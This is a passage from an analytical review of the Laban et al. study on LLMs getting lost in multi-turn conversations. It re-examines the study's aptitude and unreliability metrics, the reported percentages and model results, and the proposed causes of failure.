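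In the combined situation, the model solves three instructions in all ten runs, solves another five instructions in six runs each, and never solves the remaining two. That again makes 3 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 60 correct runs. Eight of the ten instructions have a best case of 100 and the other two have a best case of 0, so the aptitude is 80.

The paper and its preprint both give the unreliability in this last situation as 60, but it should be 50. Only the five instructions with mixed results contribute to the measure, each with a gap of 100, and 5 × 100 / 10 = 50. The error does not affect the real results, and unreliability in the example still rises by more than aptitude falls. Laban and colleagues write that this combined pattern is the one they observed.

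### What happened to the fifteen models

The paper includes a chart of each model's aptitude, worst-case score and unreliability in every condition, rounded to whole numbers. It doesn't give averages across the models, but they are easy to calculate. The percentages in the last column are relative to the FULL value.

| Average over fifteen models | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Change, FULL to SHARDED | Relative change |
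|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude | 76.2 | 74.9 | 64.5 | −11.7 points | −15% |
| Worst-case score | 52.7 | 48.7 | 14.6 | −38.1 points | −72% |
| Unreliability | 23.5 | 26.1 | 49.9 | +26.4 points | +112% |

When the instruction came in pieces, the best-case score fell by about 12 points and the worst-case score fell by about 38, losing nearly three quarters of its value.

The two graded tasks lower the aptitude figure of 76, as they do the overall averages, so it doesn't mean that the models failed a quarter of the tasks even in their better runs.

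Rewording the instruction makes results slightly less consistent. In the CONCAT column, where all the shards are in one message, aptitude is about one point lower than in FULL, the worst-case score is four points lower, and unreliability is two to three points higher. Almost all of the increase in unreliability therefore appears only when the shards are spread over a conversation.

The models differ a great deal in FULL and much less in SHARDED. The table lists them in the paper's order, from lowest to highest average score in FULL.

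| Model | FULL: aptitude | worst case | unreliability | SHARDED: aptitude | worst case | unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 16 | 49 | 59 | 3 | 56 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67 | 20 | 47 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 68 | 39 | 29 | 54 | 9 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 55 | 20 | 62 | 13 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 58 | 14 | 65 | 18 | 47 |
| Phi-4 | 81 | 42 | 39 | 70 | 7 | 63 |
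| Command A | 76 | 59 | 17 | 62 | 19 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 | 61 | 13 | 65 | 17 | 48 |
| o3 | 79 | 58 | 21 | 68 | 18 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 60 | 21 | 66 | 18 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 63 | 15 | 65 | 14 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 59 | 22 | 66 | 18 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 63 | 19 | 74 | 19 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 68 | 14 | 71 | 24 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 70 | 13 | 71 | 20 | 50 |

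Laban and colleagues conclude that models with higher aptitude are more reliable when they receive the whole instruction at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 have aptitudes of 83 and 82, and unreliability of 13 and 14. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 have the lowest aptitudes and unreliability of nearly 50. The researchers link this to the familiar argument that better models need less careful prompting because small variations in a prompt affect them less.

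The relation between aptitude and unreliability in FULL depends heavily on the weakest models. Without Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4, the other eleven models show no clear relation. For example, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B are just as reliable as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, although their aptitudes are about nine points lower.

Phi-4 looks like an exception, with one of the highest aptitudes and the third-highest unreliability. This is mostly because Phi-4 was not tested on the Summary task. Summary scores are low, so leaving them out raises a model's average aptitude. On the other five tasks, Phi-4 averaged 67 in FULL and GPT-4o-mini averaged 77, yet the chart shows a higher aptitude for Phi-4. The omission probably raises Phi-4's unreliability too, since summary scores have less room to vary than scores that are either 0 or 100.

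The differences in unreliability between models nearly disappear in SHARDED, where every model except Phi-4 scores between 44 and 56. Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from 13 in FULL to 50 in SHARDED, and Llama 3.1 8B rises from 49 to 56, so the gap between them shrinks from 36 points to 6. Laban and colleagues would like developers to bring unreliability in multi-turn conversations below 15. Four of the fifteen models meet that standard in FULL, and none comes close in SHARDED.

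The worst-case scores explain most of this convergence. No model's worst-case score is above 24 in SHARDED. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 50 points, from 70 in FULL to 20, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 13, from 16 to 3, and could not have fallen much further. The effect is even clearer in OLMo 2, whose aptitude fell by 17 points and worst-case score by 18. Its unreliability therefore rose by only one point, although no other model lost a larger share of its average score.

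Aptitude did not converge in the same way. Laban and colleagues write that better models tend to have "slightly higher" aptitude in multi-turn conversations, but the SHARDED values range from 50 for OLMo 2 to 74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a wider range than the 65 to 83 in FULL. A stronger model still gives better results on a good run, but its bad runs are almost as bad as those of other models.

### Where 15%, 16% and 112% come from

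Both of the paper's percentages follow from the averages over the fifteen models:

loss of aptitude: (76.2 − 64.5) / 76.2 = 15%

increase in unreliability: (49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 = 112%

The paper's opening illustration gives the loss of aptitude as 15%, and its results section gives it as 16%. Windows Central reported 15%, and The Decoder reported 16% in 2025. The chart's whole numbers give 15.3%, or 15.4% if each model's percentage loss is calculated before averaging. Both results are close to 15.5%, where rounding changes from 15% to 16%, and the unrounded data could easily shift them by a tenth of a point or two, so the discrepancy is probably due to rounding.

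The 112% increase in unreliability is much more sensitive to the method. It compares the average unreliability in the two conditions. For the 39% drop in performance, the researchers calculated a percentage for each model and averaged those. That method would put the increase in unreliability at about 150%, because the models that were steadiest in FULL had very large relative increases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose by 285% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 14%, although they ended up at 50 and 56 points. Much of the percentage reflects how steady a model was to begin with, so the change in average unreliability, from about 24 to 50 points, is easier to interpret.

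The percentages also exaggerate the difference between the two changes, because the 15% fall in aptitude is from a base of 76 points and the 112% rise in unreliability is from a base of 24. In points, aptitude fell by 12 and unreliability rose by 26.

Nor can one add these changes together to get the drop in average performance. The increase in unreliability already contains the change in aptitude, because it is the loss in the worst case minus the loss in the best case:

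38.1 − 11.7 = 26.4

A fall in aptitude by itself reduces unreliability. If the best case had stayed at 76 while the worst case fell to 15, unreliability would have been about 62 instead of 50.

The average score over all six tasks also fell by 26 points, but it is a coincidence that this equals the increase in unreliability. In the appendix's hypothetical experiment, the average falls by 30 points in every scenario, while unreliability rises by 0, 50 or 90. In the real data, the drop in the average lies between the 12 points lost in the best case and the 38 lost in the worst. If every run had lost only as much as the best case, the average would have dropped by 12 points, less than half of the actual loss.

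Laban and colleagues call the loss of aptitude "non-significant" in their results section but report no statistical test there. If they mean that the loss could be due to chance, their own chart is evidence against that, since it shows all fifteen models losing between 6 and 17 points. If gains and losses were equally likely and the models independent, the probability of fifteen losses would be 1 in 32,768. The models are not fully independent, since they all received the same instructions, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a uniform pattern.

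The researchers more likely mean that the loss is small, as their abstract calls it "minor". It is small compared with the drop in worst-case scores, but 12 points is more than the difference in FULL between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores in the study, yet its good conversations in SHARDED scored on average about the same (71) as its bad replies to the complete instruction in FULL (70).

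### "Reliability tanks by 112%"

The 112% figure has caused more confusion in news reports than any other in the study. Windows Central wrote in its headline that "reliability tanks by 112%", which is impossible because a score that can't go below zero can't fall by more than 100%. The article itself correctly describes an increase in unreliability.

The paper defines reliability as 100 minus unreliability. Average reliability fell from 76.5 in FULL to 50.1 in SHARDED, a drop of 26 points, or 35%. The same change is a 112% increase in unreliability, because unreliability was only 23.5 in FULL.

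Like 112.ua, the March 2026 blog post *Microsoft Research and Salesforce Reveal Dialogue Reduces LLM Reliability* treated the figure as a count of mistakes, reporting "errors and failures increasing by 112%". Unreliability doesn't measure how often a model is wrong, so a model that fails every time has an error rate of 100% and an unreliability of 0. In the appendix's experiment, the error rate rises from 10% to 40% in all three situations, including the one in which unreliability doesn't change.

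A model can be highly unreliable and still usually be right. If an instruction is scored pass or fail and the model solves it in eight runs out of ten, its unreliability on that instruction is 100, the maximum.

The 50-point gap between a model's best and worst results on one task is an average. On a binary instruction that a model solves in some runs and fails in others, the gap is the full 100 points. The Decoder reported the 112% figure correctly in 2025 but presented 50 points as the maximum gap.

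## Does the split show two separate failures?

In their abstract, Laban and colleagues divide the drop in performance into a minor loss of aptitude and a significant increase in unreliability. This suggests that when a request arrives in pieces, models keep most of their ability and mainly lose consistency. *SeDT* (2026), a later paper on making multi-turn conversations more reliable, accepts the split without question and describes the problem as "an unreliability explosion".

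The two percentages aren't enough to establish two separate failures. A single drop in a model's chance of success on every pass-or-fail task could triple its unreliability while leaving its aptitude almost the same. The study's good evidence that multi-turn conversations are unstable comes mainly from a smaller experiment with the temperature setting.

### Two successes out of ten

On a binary task, aptitude and unreliability depend only on how many of the ten runs succeed. If the percentiles use linear interpolation, as in NumPy's default, the possible values for one instruction are:

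| Successful runs | Aptitude | Worst case | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A model that solves an instruction in all ten FULL runs but in only two of ten SHARDED runs has lost 80% of its successes, but its aptitude on that instruction is still 100. Average aptitude on these tasks is roughly the share of instructions the model solved at least twice, and the average worst-case score is roughly the share it solved at least nine times.

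Other percentile rules would give different values. The teaching notebook *Percentiles*, for example, defines a percentile as the value at a particular rank. Without interpolation, the 10th percentile of ten scores is usually the lowest score, so an instruction with nine successes would have an unreliability of 100 instead of 10.

The results of the temperature experiment indicate that the researchers used linear interpolation. The experiment had 40 instructions with binary scores and 20 runs each. With interpolation, the unreliability of a single instruction can only be 0, 10 or 100, so an average over 40 instructions must be a multiple of 0.25. All 30 published averages fit this pattern, allowing for rounding to one decimal place. Without interpolation, they would have to be multiples of 2.5, which 16.0 and 2.8 are not.

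### A uniform fall from 90% to 65%

The following calculation isn't in the paper. Imagine a model that has the same chance *p* of solving every instruction, with independent runs. The number of successes *K* in ten runs then follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(*K* = *k*) = [10! / (*k*! (10 − *k*)!)] × *p*<sup>k</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>10−k</sup>

Weighting the values in the table by these probabilities gives the expected aptitude and unreliability:

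*A* = 100 × Pr(*K* ≥ 2) + 10 × Pr(*K* = 1)

*U* = 100 × Pr(2 ≤ *K* ≤ 8) + 10 × [Pr(*K* = 1) + Pr(*K* = 9)]

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each run, it gets all ten runs right on 34.9% of instructions, nine right on 38.7%, and two to eight right on 26.4%. It almost never gets fewer than two right. Unreliability is therefore 26.4 plus a tenth of 38.7, or 30.3.

When the chance of success is 65%, 1.3% of instructions have ten successes, 7.2% have nine, and 91.4% have between two and eight. Unreliability is 91.4 + 0.7 = 92.1, and aptitude has fallen by less than a tenth of a point.

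| Chance of success on every task | Aptitude | Worst case | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 65% | 100 | 8 | 92 |
| 50% | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| 20% | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

This imaginary model has become worse at everything, and the whole decline appears as unreliability in the measures. The size of the increase also depends on the percentile rule. With interpolation, unreliability triples from 30 to 92. Without it, unreliability would rise by only about half, from 65 to 99.

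Unreliability is highest when a model succeeds about half the time and lower at both extremes. A model that solves each task 10% of the time has the same unreliability score as one that solves each task 90% of the time. A model that starts near 100% will therefore usually become less reliable as its success rate falls toward 50%, whatever causes the drop.

This helps explain a pattern in the real results. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 96% on the binary tasks in FULL, and its unreliability rose by 37 points in SHARDED. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 averaged only 60% and 52%, so their results were already mixed, and their unreliability rose by 7 points and 1 point.

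Replacing percentiles with another measure of spread wouldn't remove the problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, uses the variance of pass-or-fail results divided by its maximum, 0.25. For a chance of success *p*, that ratio is *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.25, which rises from 0.36 to 0.91 when *p* falls from 90% to 65%.

### One handicap, two symptoms

The uniform model, which gives every instruction the same chance of success, is too simple because real instructions differ in difficulty. Under that model, unreliability on the binary tasks in SHARDED would be well above 90. In the temperature experiment, which used only binary tasks, it was 50 for GPT-4o-mini and 41 for GPT-4o at the default setting, so many instructions must have had success rates near 0% or 100%. Aptitude also fell by 12 points in the main experiment, which the uniform model doesn't predict.

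A second invented example allows for differences in difficulty, with 100 instructions, of which 50 are easy, 35 medium and 15 hard. It assumes that spreading an instruction over several messages divides its odds of success by 20, whatever its difficulty. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by 20 leaves odds of 0.95 to 1, or a 49% chance.

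| Instructions | Chance of success in FULL | Chance of success in SHARDED |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 99.9% | 98% |
| 35 medium | 95% | 49% |
| 15 hard | 30% | 2% |

The binomial calculation for each group, with ten runs per instruction, gives these overall results:

| Measure | FULL | SHARDED | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 88 | 66 | −24% |
| Aptitude | 98 | 85 | −13% |
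| Unreliability | 17 | 36 | +113% |

The study's figures for aptitude and unreliability were −15% and +112%. The example's close match to these figures means little, because its group sizes, starting chances and factor of 20 are made up, and other choices would give other percentages. But in the example, a single cause produces both changes: the same handicap on every instruction. It makes the hard instructions nearly impossible, which lowers aptitude, and leaves the medium ones with about a 50% chance of success, which raises unreliability. A small loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability can therefore come from the same failure.

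Laban and colleagues would probably reply that this is what they mean by unreliability. In the example from their appendix, a model goes from solving nine instructions every time to solving each of them only in most runs, and they call this a loss of reliability. The name fits from a user's point of view, because the outcome has become harder to predict and a fresh attempt may well work.

That reply is reasonable as a definition. Unreliability describes how the successes and failures are distributed, but the researchers also write that the drop in performance is "due in large part to increased model unreliability", which makes it sound like a cause. The same distribution could come from a model that is as capable of the task as before but easily disrupted, or from one that has become worse at the task.

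### What the small loss of aptitude does establish

The split rules out one explanation, that SHARDED made a large group of instructions impossible and left the rest untouched. In that case, best-case and worst-case scores would have fallen together and unreliability would not have risen. In the main experiment, aptitude fell by 15% while the worst-case score fell by 72%. The models could still do most of the tasks they could do with a complete request, in at least some conversations.

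Aptitude matters to anyone deciding whether to start again, but it doesn't measure how often a new attempt would work. It is 100 whether a model succeeds in two conversations out of ten or eight. In the first case, a user would need five conversations on average to get one right answer, while in the second, one or two would usually be enough.

A count of successes for each instruction would show the difference. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 questions for AI agents that operate a scientific simulator, includes such a count for an agent running on GPT-5.1. Over four runs, the agent was right in some runs and wrong in others on 118 questions, and always right or always wrong on the other 82. The paper by Laban and colleagues has no comparable table, although ten runs per instruction would be enough to make one.

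Later studies have applied the two measures to other kinds of task and found that aptitude and unreliability don't always change together in the same way. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models on 750 questions that require combining several facts. They let the models look up documents, ran each question five times per condition, and scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer.

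When the questions arrived in pieces and the search used everything the user had written so far, average scores fell by 5.1 points. Aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, while unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7, an increase of 47%. This is the same pattern as in the original study, and the same objection applies.

In that study, Handa and Azad found that the unreliability of one model, Gemma-4-31B, nearly doubled even though its average score fell by only 0.7 points. A general fall in success therefore can't explain the increase. The model's results on individual questions must have become more mixed, with gains on some questions roughly offsetting losses on others. This shows that unreliability can rise without much loss of average performance, at least for one model on one kind of task.

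*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a change mainly in aptitude. It tested whether AI systems could identify the component responsible for each of 90 failures in computer services. With OpenAI's Luna model, the share of cases solved at least once was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for two agents that investigated step by step than for a system that made a single call to the model. Unreliability was similar, at 30 to 36 points.

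This comparison differs from the one Laban and colleagues made, although the paper presents its result as the opposite of theirs. The step-by-step agents could choose which data to examine, so additional steps gave them more information, while the single call had to rely on evidence selected by fixed rules. In the Microsoft–Salesforce study, the total information was the same whether it came in one message or several. The result still shows that aptitude can reflect a real difference when one system solves cases that another never solves.

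### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who run an AI system several times on the same task often use two simpler measures. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and is common in tests of programming ability. The stricter pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, and suits tasks such as customer service, where a system has to work every time.

If an instruction has *c* successes in *n* runs, one can estimate both by counting the possible groups of *k* runs. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*:

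pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass@3 and pass^3 can differ between instructions that have the same aptitude and unreliability. If a model succeeds in two of ten runs of an instruction, pass@3 is 53% and pass^3 is 0%. If it succeeds in eight, pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 47%. Aptitude and unreliability are both 100 in either case.

Pass@k and pass^k are no better at separating ability from steadiness, though. If the chance of success on every task falls from 90% to 65%, pass@3 falls from 99.9% to 95.7%, while pass^3 falls from 72.9% to 27.5%. Most of the loss again appears in pass^3, the measure of consistency. The advantage of these measures is that their names include the number of attempts. A high pass@10 means that a model usually succeeds at least once in ten tries, which is clearly a weaker claim than that it has kept its ability.

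*Free to Look, Free to Reason* used three runs per case and replaced the percentiles with the best and worst results. Aptitude then becomes the share of cases solved at least once (pass@3), and subtracting unreliability from it gives the share solved every time (pass^3).

*ERGO* (2025), a paper on resetting conversations that go wrong, kept the percentiles but also used only three runs. With linear interpolation, any mixture of successes and failures in three runs gives an unreliability of 80. The uniform fall from 90% to 65% would raise average unreliability from 22 to 55 with three runs, and from 30 to 92 with ten. Unreliability scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

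### Credit for the best attempt

Scoring each SHARDED conversation by its best answer attempt raises average performance and can also make the loss of aptitude look smaller than it is.

Aptitude is especially sensitive to lucky answers because two successes in ten are enough for a full score. Suppose a model can never combine the pieces of a certain kind of instruction, but has a 10% chance per conversation of guessing the answer before the last piece arrives. These instructions would have an average aptitude of 30, as in the last row of the uniform-loss table. If the chance were 20%, the average would be 65.

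The rule also hides one kind of failure. A binary conversation ends at the first correct answer, but in real use the user might continue with more information, and the model might then replace that answer with a wrong one.

On the two graded tasks, the final score is the best of several drafts. If five drafts had independent scores from the same normal distribution, the best score would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and vary about a third less from run to run than a single draft's score. This would raise aptitude and reduce unreliability. The real effect is probably smaller, since each draft builds on earlier ones and the first drafts lack information.

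*ERGO* avoids this problem for table captions by scoring only the final version, although it still counts a correct answer at any turn on the binary tasks. Laban and colleagues don't report how many successes came before the last shard, so it's unclear how much the rule affects the scores. The true loss of aptitude is probably somewhat larger than 15%.

### Randomness from the simulated user

FULL and SHARDED also differ in how much the input varies between runs, which affects unreliability. In FULL, the model receives exactly the same text in all ten runs. On the binary tasks in SHARDED, the simulated user may choose a different shard or different words each time, so the ten conversations for one instruction can differ somewhat even before the model under test makes any random choices.

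This variation is realistic in that real users also express themselves differently from one occasion to the next. But people vary the wording of complete requests too, and FULL doesn't include that variation. Some of the difference in unreliability could therefore come from the simulated user rather than the model's handling of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues ran an experiment that gives an idea of how much. They tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on ten instructions from each of the four binary tasks, setting the temperature of the assistant (the model under test) to 1, 0.5 or 0. In SHARDED, they also varied the simulated user's temperature over the same values, for nine combinations. They ran each instruction 20 times per combination, twice as many as in the main experiment, to estimate the percentiles better.

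The table shows average unreliability in points.

| Model and assistant temperature | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED, user at 1 | SHARDED, user at 0.5 | SHARDED, user at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini at 1 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 49.8 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini at 0.5 | 15.0 | 17.8 | 46.8 | 34.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini at 0 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 51.0 | 40.5 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o at 1 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 35.8 |
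| GPT-4o at 0.5 | 8.0 | 17.8 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o at 0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 29.7 |

The simulated user contributes to unreliability. With the assistant at temperature 1, lowering the user's temperature from 1 to 0 reduces unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5 for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.0 to 35.8 for GPT-4o. These drops are about a third of the original gap between FULL and SHARDED for GPT-4o-mini and about a fifth for GPT-4o. The shares are rough because, with 40 instructions, each SHARDED figure has a standard error of up to about 8 points, and unreliability doesn't fall steadily as the temperature is lowered.

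Laban and colleagues report that lowering the assistant's temperature to 0 cut unreliability by 50 to 80% in the two single-message conditions. In SHARDED, they found no improvement for GPT-4o-mini at any user temperature and a reduction of 15 to 20% for GPT-4o. Their table doesn't quite support the claim of no improvement, because GPT-4o-mini's unreliability fell from 38.5 to 30.5, a reduction of 21%, when the user's temperature was 0.

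Lowering both temperatures together had a larger effect, reducing unreliability from 49.8 to 30.5 for GPT-4o-mini (a 39% drop) and from 41.0 to 29.7 for GPT-4o (a 28% drop). The Decoder therefore overstated the result somewhat when it reported in 2025 that a lower temperature made no meaningful difference. But with both temperatures at 0, about 30 points of unreliability remained in SHARDED, compared with 6.8 and 2.8 points in FULL.

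### Why conversations still differ at temperature 0

Temperature 0 is not fully deterministic because computers have limited arithmetic precision and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many requests together may not always add the numbers in the same order.

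These differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, the model may pick one in one run and the other in the next. In FULL, this can change only one reply. In SHARDED, the simulated user may respond to the altered reply with different wording or a different shard, which then changes the model's next reply.

At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 in FULL and 29.7 in SHARDED. With linear interpolation, these scores mean that at most one of the 40 instructions had clearly mixed results (at least three successes and three failures in 20 runs) in FULL, while between nine and eleven did in SHARDED.

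This is better evidence than the 112% increase that unreliability is a separate problem. A model that had only become less capable, and that ran with almost no randomness, would tend to fail on the same instructions every time. Its average score would drop, but its unreliability would stay low. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini instead succeeded in some conversations and failed in others on the same instruction, although those conversations initially differed only slightly. The experiment covers just two models from one company, and some of the remaining variation may start with the simulated user. Even so, it shows that very small differences can determine whether a model answers correctly when a request is spread over several messages.

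## Why do some runs go wrong and fail to recover?

In the pastry conversation that Laban and colleagues print in full, Llama 3.1 8B answered 45,000 calories instead of the correct 85,000. Its first reply already contained made-up information.

In turn 1, the simulated user asks only for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries, without describing them. The model makes up four pastries instead of responding with a clarifying question. They are a chocolate croissant, a raspberry mille-feuille, a hazelnut tiramisu strip and an apple square, each with an invented calorie count, such as 250 for the croissant.

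In turn 2, the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its list as a fifth type of pastry, guesses 85 calories per roll and gets 17,000. In turn 3, it adds 300 mini blueberry muffins as a sixth type, guesses 120 calories each and gets 36,000.

In turn 4, the user explains that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one. The model applies this to the four pastries it made up, calculating about 107 calories for a mini mille-feuille, but does not update the rolls and muffins. Once the user gives the real calorie counts in turns 5 and 6, the model gets the rolls and then the muffins right, but it never adds the two figures.

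Laban and colleagues conclude that the early assumptions made the conversation needlessly complicated, and that the model eventually forgot it had to find a total. The first four turns fit this explanation well. But the invented pastries don't appear in the last two replies, and the final mistake was leaving out an addition. The user asked for a total only in turn 1, and by the end the model was just answering each new message. It might have made the same mistake without the invented pastries. Llama 3.1 8B also failed 36% of its Math runs in FULL, so some of its failures have nothing to do with multi-turn conversation.

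The researchers looked for more general patterns in the logs of the main experiment and identified four behaviors that accompany failure. Most of these analyses can show only a correlation, because they compare existing conversations without changing a behavior to measure its effect on the score.

### Early answers

The researchers sorted conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for Code and Math, because on the other four tasks the models usually answered in the first turn. When the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, the average score was 30.9. It rose to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4 when the first attempt came in the second, third, fourth and last fifths.

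All fifteen models scored higher in the last fifth than in the first. GPT-4o had the largest increase, from 36.0 to 90.4. Four models' scores dip at some point, although the paper describes a steady rise for every model. DeepSeek-R1's score, for example, drops from 66.4 in the fourth fifth to 50.2 in the last.

Laban and colleagues suspect that an early answer contains guesses about missing details, which conflict with what the user reveals later. The scoring rule makes this more plausible because only the best attempt counts, so an early answer can't directly lower the score.

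However, the rule that a conversation ends at the first correct answer could produce part of the pattern. Suppose a model first attempts a five-shard task in turn 3. If the answer is wrong, the conversation continues to turn 5, and the attempt counts as coming 60% of the way through. If the answer is right, the conversation ends at turn 3, and the attempt comes at the end. The researchers describe the timing as a share of the conversation's turns. If they counted only the turns that took place, every run with a correct first attempt landed in the last fifth, which would raise the score there even if timing made no difference.

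The number of shards may matter too. In a conversation of three or four turns, the first turn takes up more than 20% of the total, so the first-fifth group would include only conversations of five turns or more. These tend to come from more complicated instructions.

A proper test would make a model wait before answering and compare the results. The researchers came closest when they told GPT-4o that information might be missing and that it could ask questions, which raised its average score by about one point. They noticed that the hint changed its behavior but did not report how much later it answered, so the small gain is weak evidence about the effect of waiting.

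### Answers that grow

The second analysis measured the length of the extracted answers on Code, Database, Data-to-Text and Summary. Answers were similar in length in FULL and CONCAT. In SHARDED, the first attempt was about as long as a FULL answer on every task except Data-to-Text, but later attempts were longer. Final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers in the single-message conditions. Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and attribute it to models building on their earlier attempts without removing the wrong assumptions.

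The averages could also rise because the mix of conversations changes. Only an instruction with many shards can lead to ten or eleven attempts, and such an instruction probably needs a longer program anyway. Conversations that succeed early also drop out of the later averages.

The researchers partly avoid this problem by comparing only correct solutions. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED, 27% more than the 668 in FULL. Correct database queries averaged 129 characters in SHARDED, 14% more than the 113 in FULL. The instructions that models still solved in SHARDED were probably the easier ones, which would normally need shorter solutions, so the true difference may be larger.

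This is fairly good evidence that the models revise old drafts when a fresh start would give a simpler result, but not that length causes failure, since all the solutions compared were correct.

### Neglect of the middle turns

On the Summary task, where new documents arrive in every turn, the citations indicate which turns influenced the summary. In summaries written in turn 2, the documents from the two turns received almost equal shares, 48% and 49%. By turn 8, the shares were very uneven:

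| Turn in which the document arrived | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations in turn 8 | 13% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 20% |

The remaining 5% or so were citations of documents the user had not provided. An even split would give each turn about 12%, so the first turn got roughly an even share and the latest turn got far more. The pattern is mostly a preference for recent turns, though Laban and colleagues describe it as a loss of the middle ones. They found it in all the models, but less in the stronger ones.

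The researchers assigned the documents to turns at random, so differences between the documents can't explain the pattern. This is good evidence that a document's position affects how often models cite it. It is less clear whether this lowers the scores, because the analysis doesn't connect citations with results. Other studies have found that models also neglect the middle of a long text in a single message. If the same happens in FULL, this neglect can't explain why SHARDED is worse. The other five tasks don't involve citations, so the pattern can't be checked there in the same way.

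*SeDT* proposes a related cause, that a plain transcript gives every earlier turn equal weight and so doesn't indicate which messages matter. The citation counts suggest a slightly different problem, because the models weighted turns unequally, according to their position.

### Long replies

For the fourth analysis, the researchers ranked each model's ten runs of each instruction by the average length of its replies. They put the two runs with the shortest replies in the first fifth, the next two in the second, and so on. Every fifth contains the same models and instructions, so neither can explain the differences between fifths. This makes the analysis the best controlled of the four comparisons.

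| Task | Shortest fifth | Middle fifth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Database | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Actions | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Math | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Data-to-Text | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Summary | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| Average | 40.7 | 40.1 | 35.6 |

The runs with the longest replies scored lowest on every task except Actions, where the shortest replies did worst. Laban and colleagues think that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later mistakes for the user's requirements. A short reply is more likely to be a single question that keeps the conversation on track.

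Failure might also make replies longer. Runs on the binary tasks end early if they succeed, so failing runs reach more of the later turns, where answers tend to be longer. On the two graded tasks, the marking puts long answers at a disadvantage, since extra words lower a caption's BLEU score and the researchers trimmed overlong summaries.

Even if long replies hurt performance, they account for little of the overall drop. The runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, about one point above the SHARDED average of 39.3 and far below the FULL average of 65.7.

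### Why reasoning didn't help o3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, lost about as much performance in SHARDED as the other thirteen models, even though such reasoning might be expected to help them notice that a request is incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 kept 61% of its FULL performance and o3 kept 64%, while the others averaged 61%. The two models' unreliability in SHARDED was also typical, at 51 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 50 for o3.

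Laban and colleagues suggest that the cause is again length. Replies from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were 33% longer on average than those from the other thirteen models, which gave them more room for assumptions. This explanation is weak because reply length made only a small difference within each model. The effect of length is also hard to separate from the other differences between these two models and the rest.

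A simpler explanation is that reasoning can't supply a fact the user hasn't yet mentioned. Reasoning helps only if it leads the model to wait, ask for the fact, or later discard its guess. On Code and Math, o3 averaged 68.0 when its first attempt came in the last fifth of the conversation, but 21.0 when it came in the first fifth. Only two of the fifteen models scored lower after attempts that early, so o3's extra reasoning evidently didn't repair most of those conversations.

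This finding comes from the May 2025 preprint by Laban and colleagues and covers only two models. In February 2026, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, reported a similar result for a newer reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's average score on the four binary tasks fell from 94.7% with complete instructions to 60.8% with sharded ones. The paper gives a different account of the whole problem.

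### Solving the wrong problem

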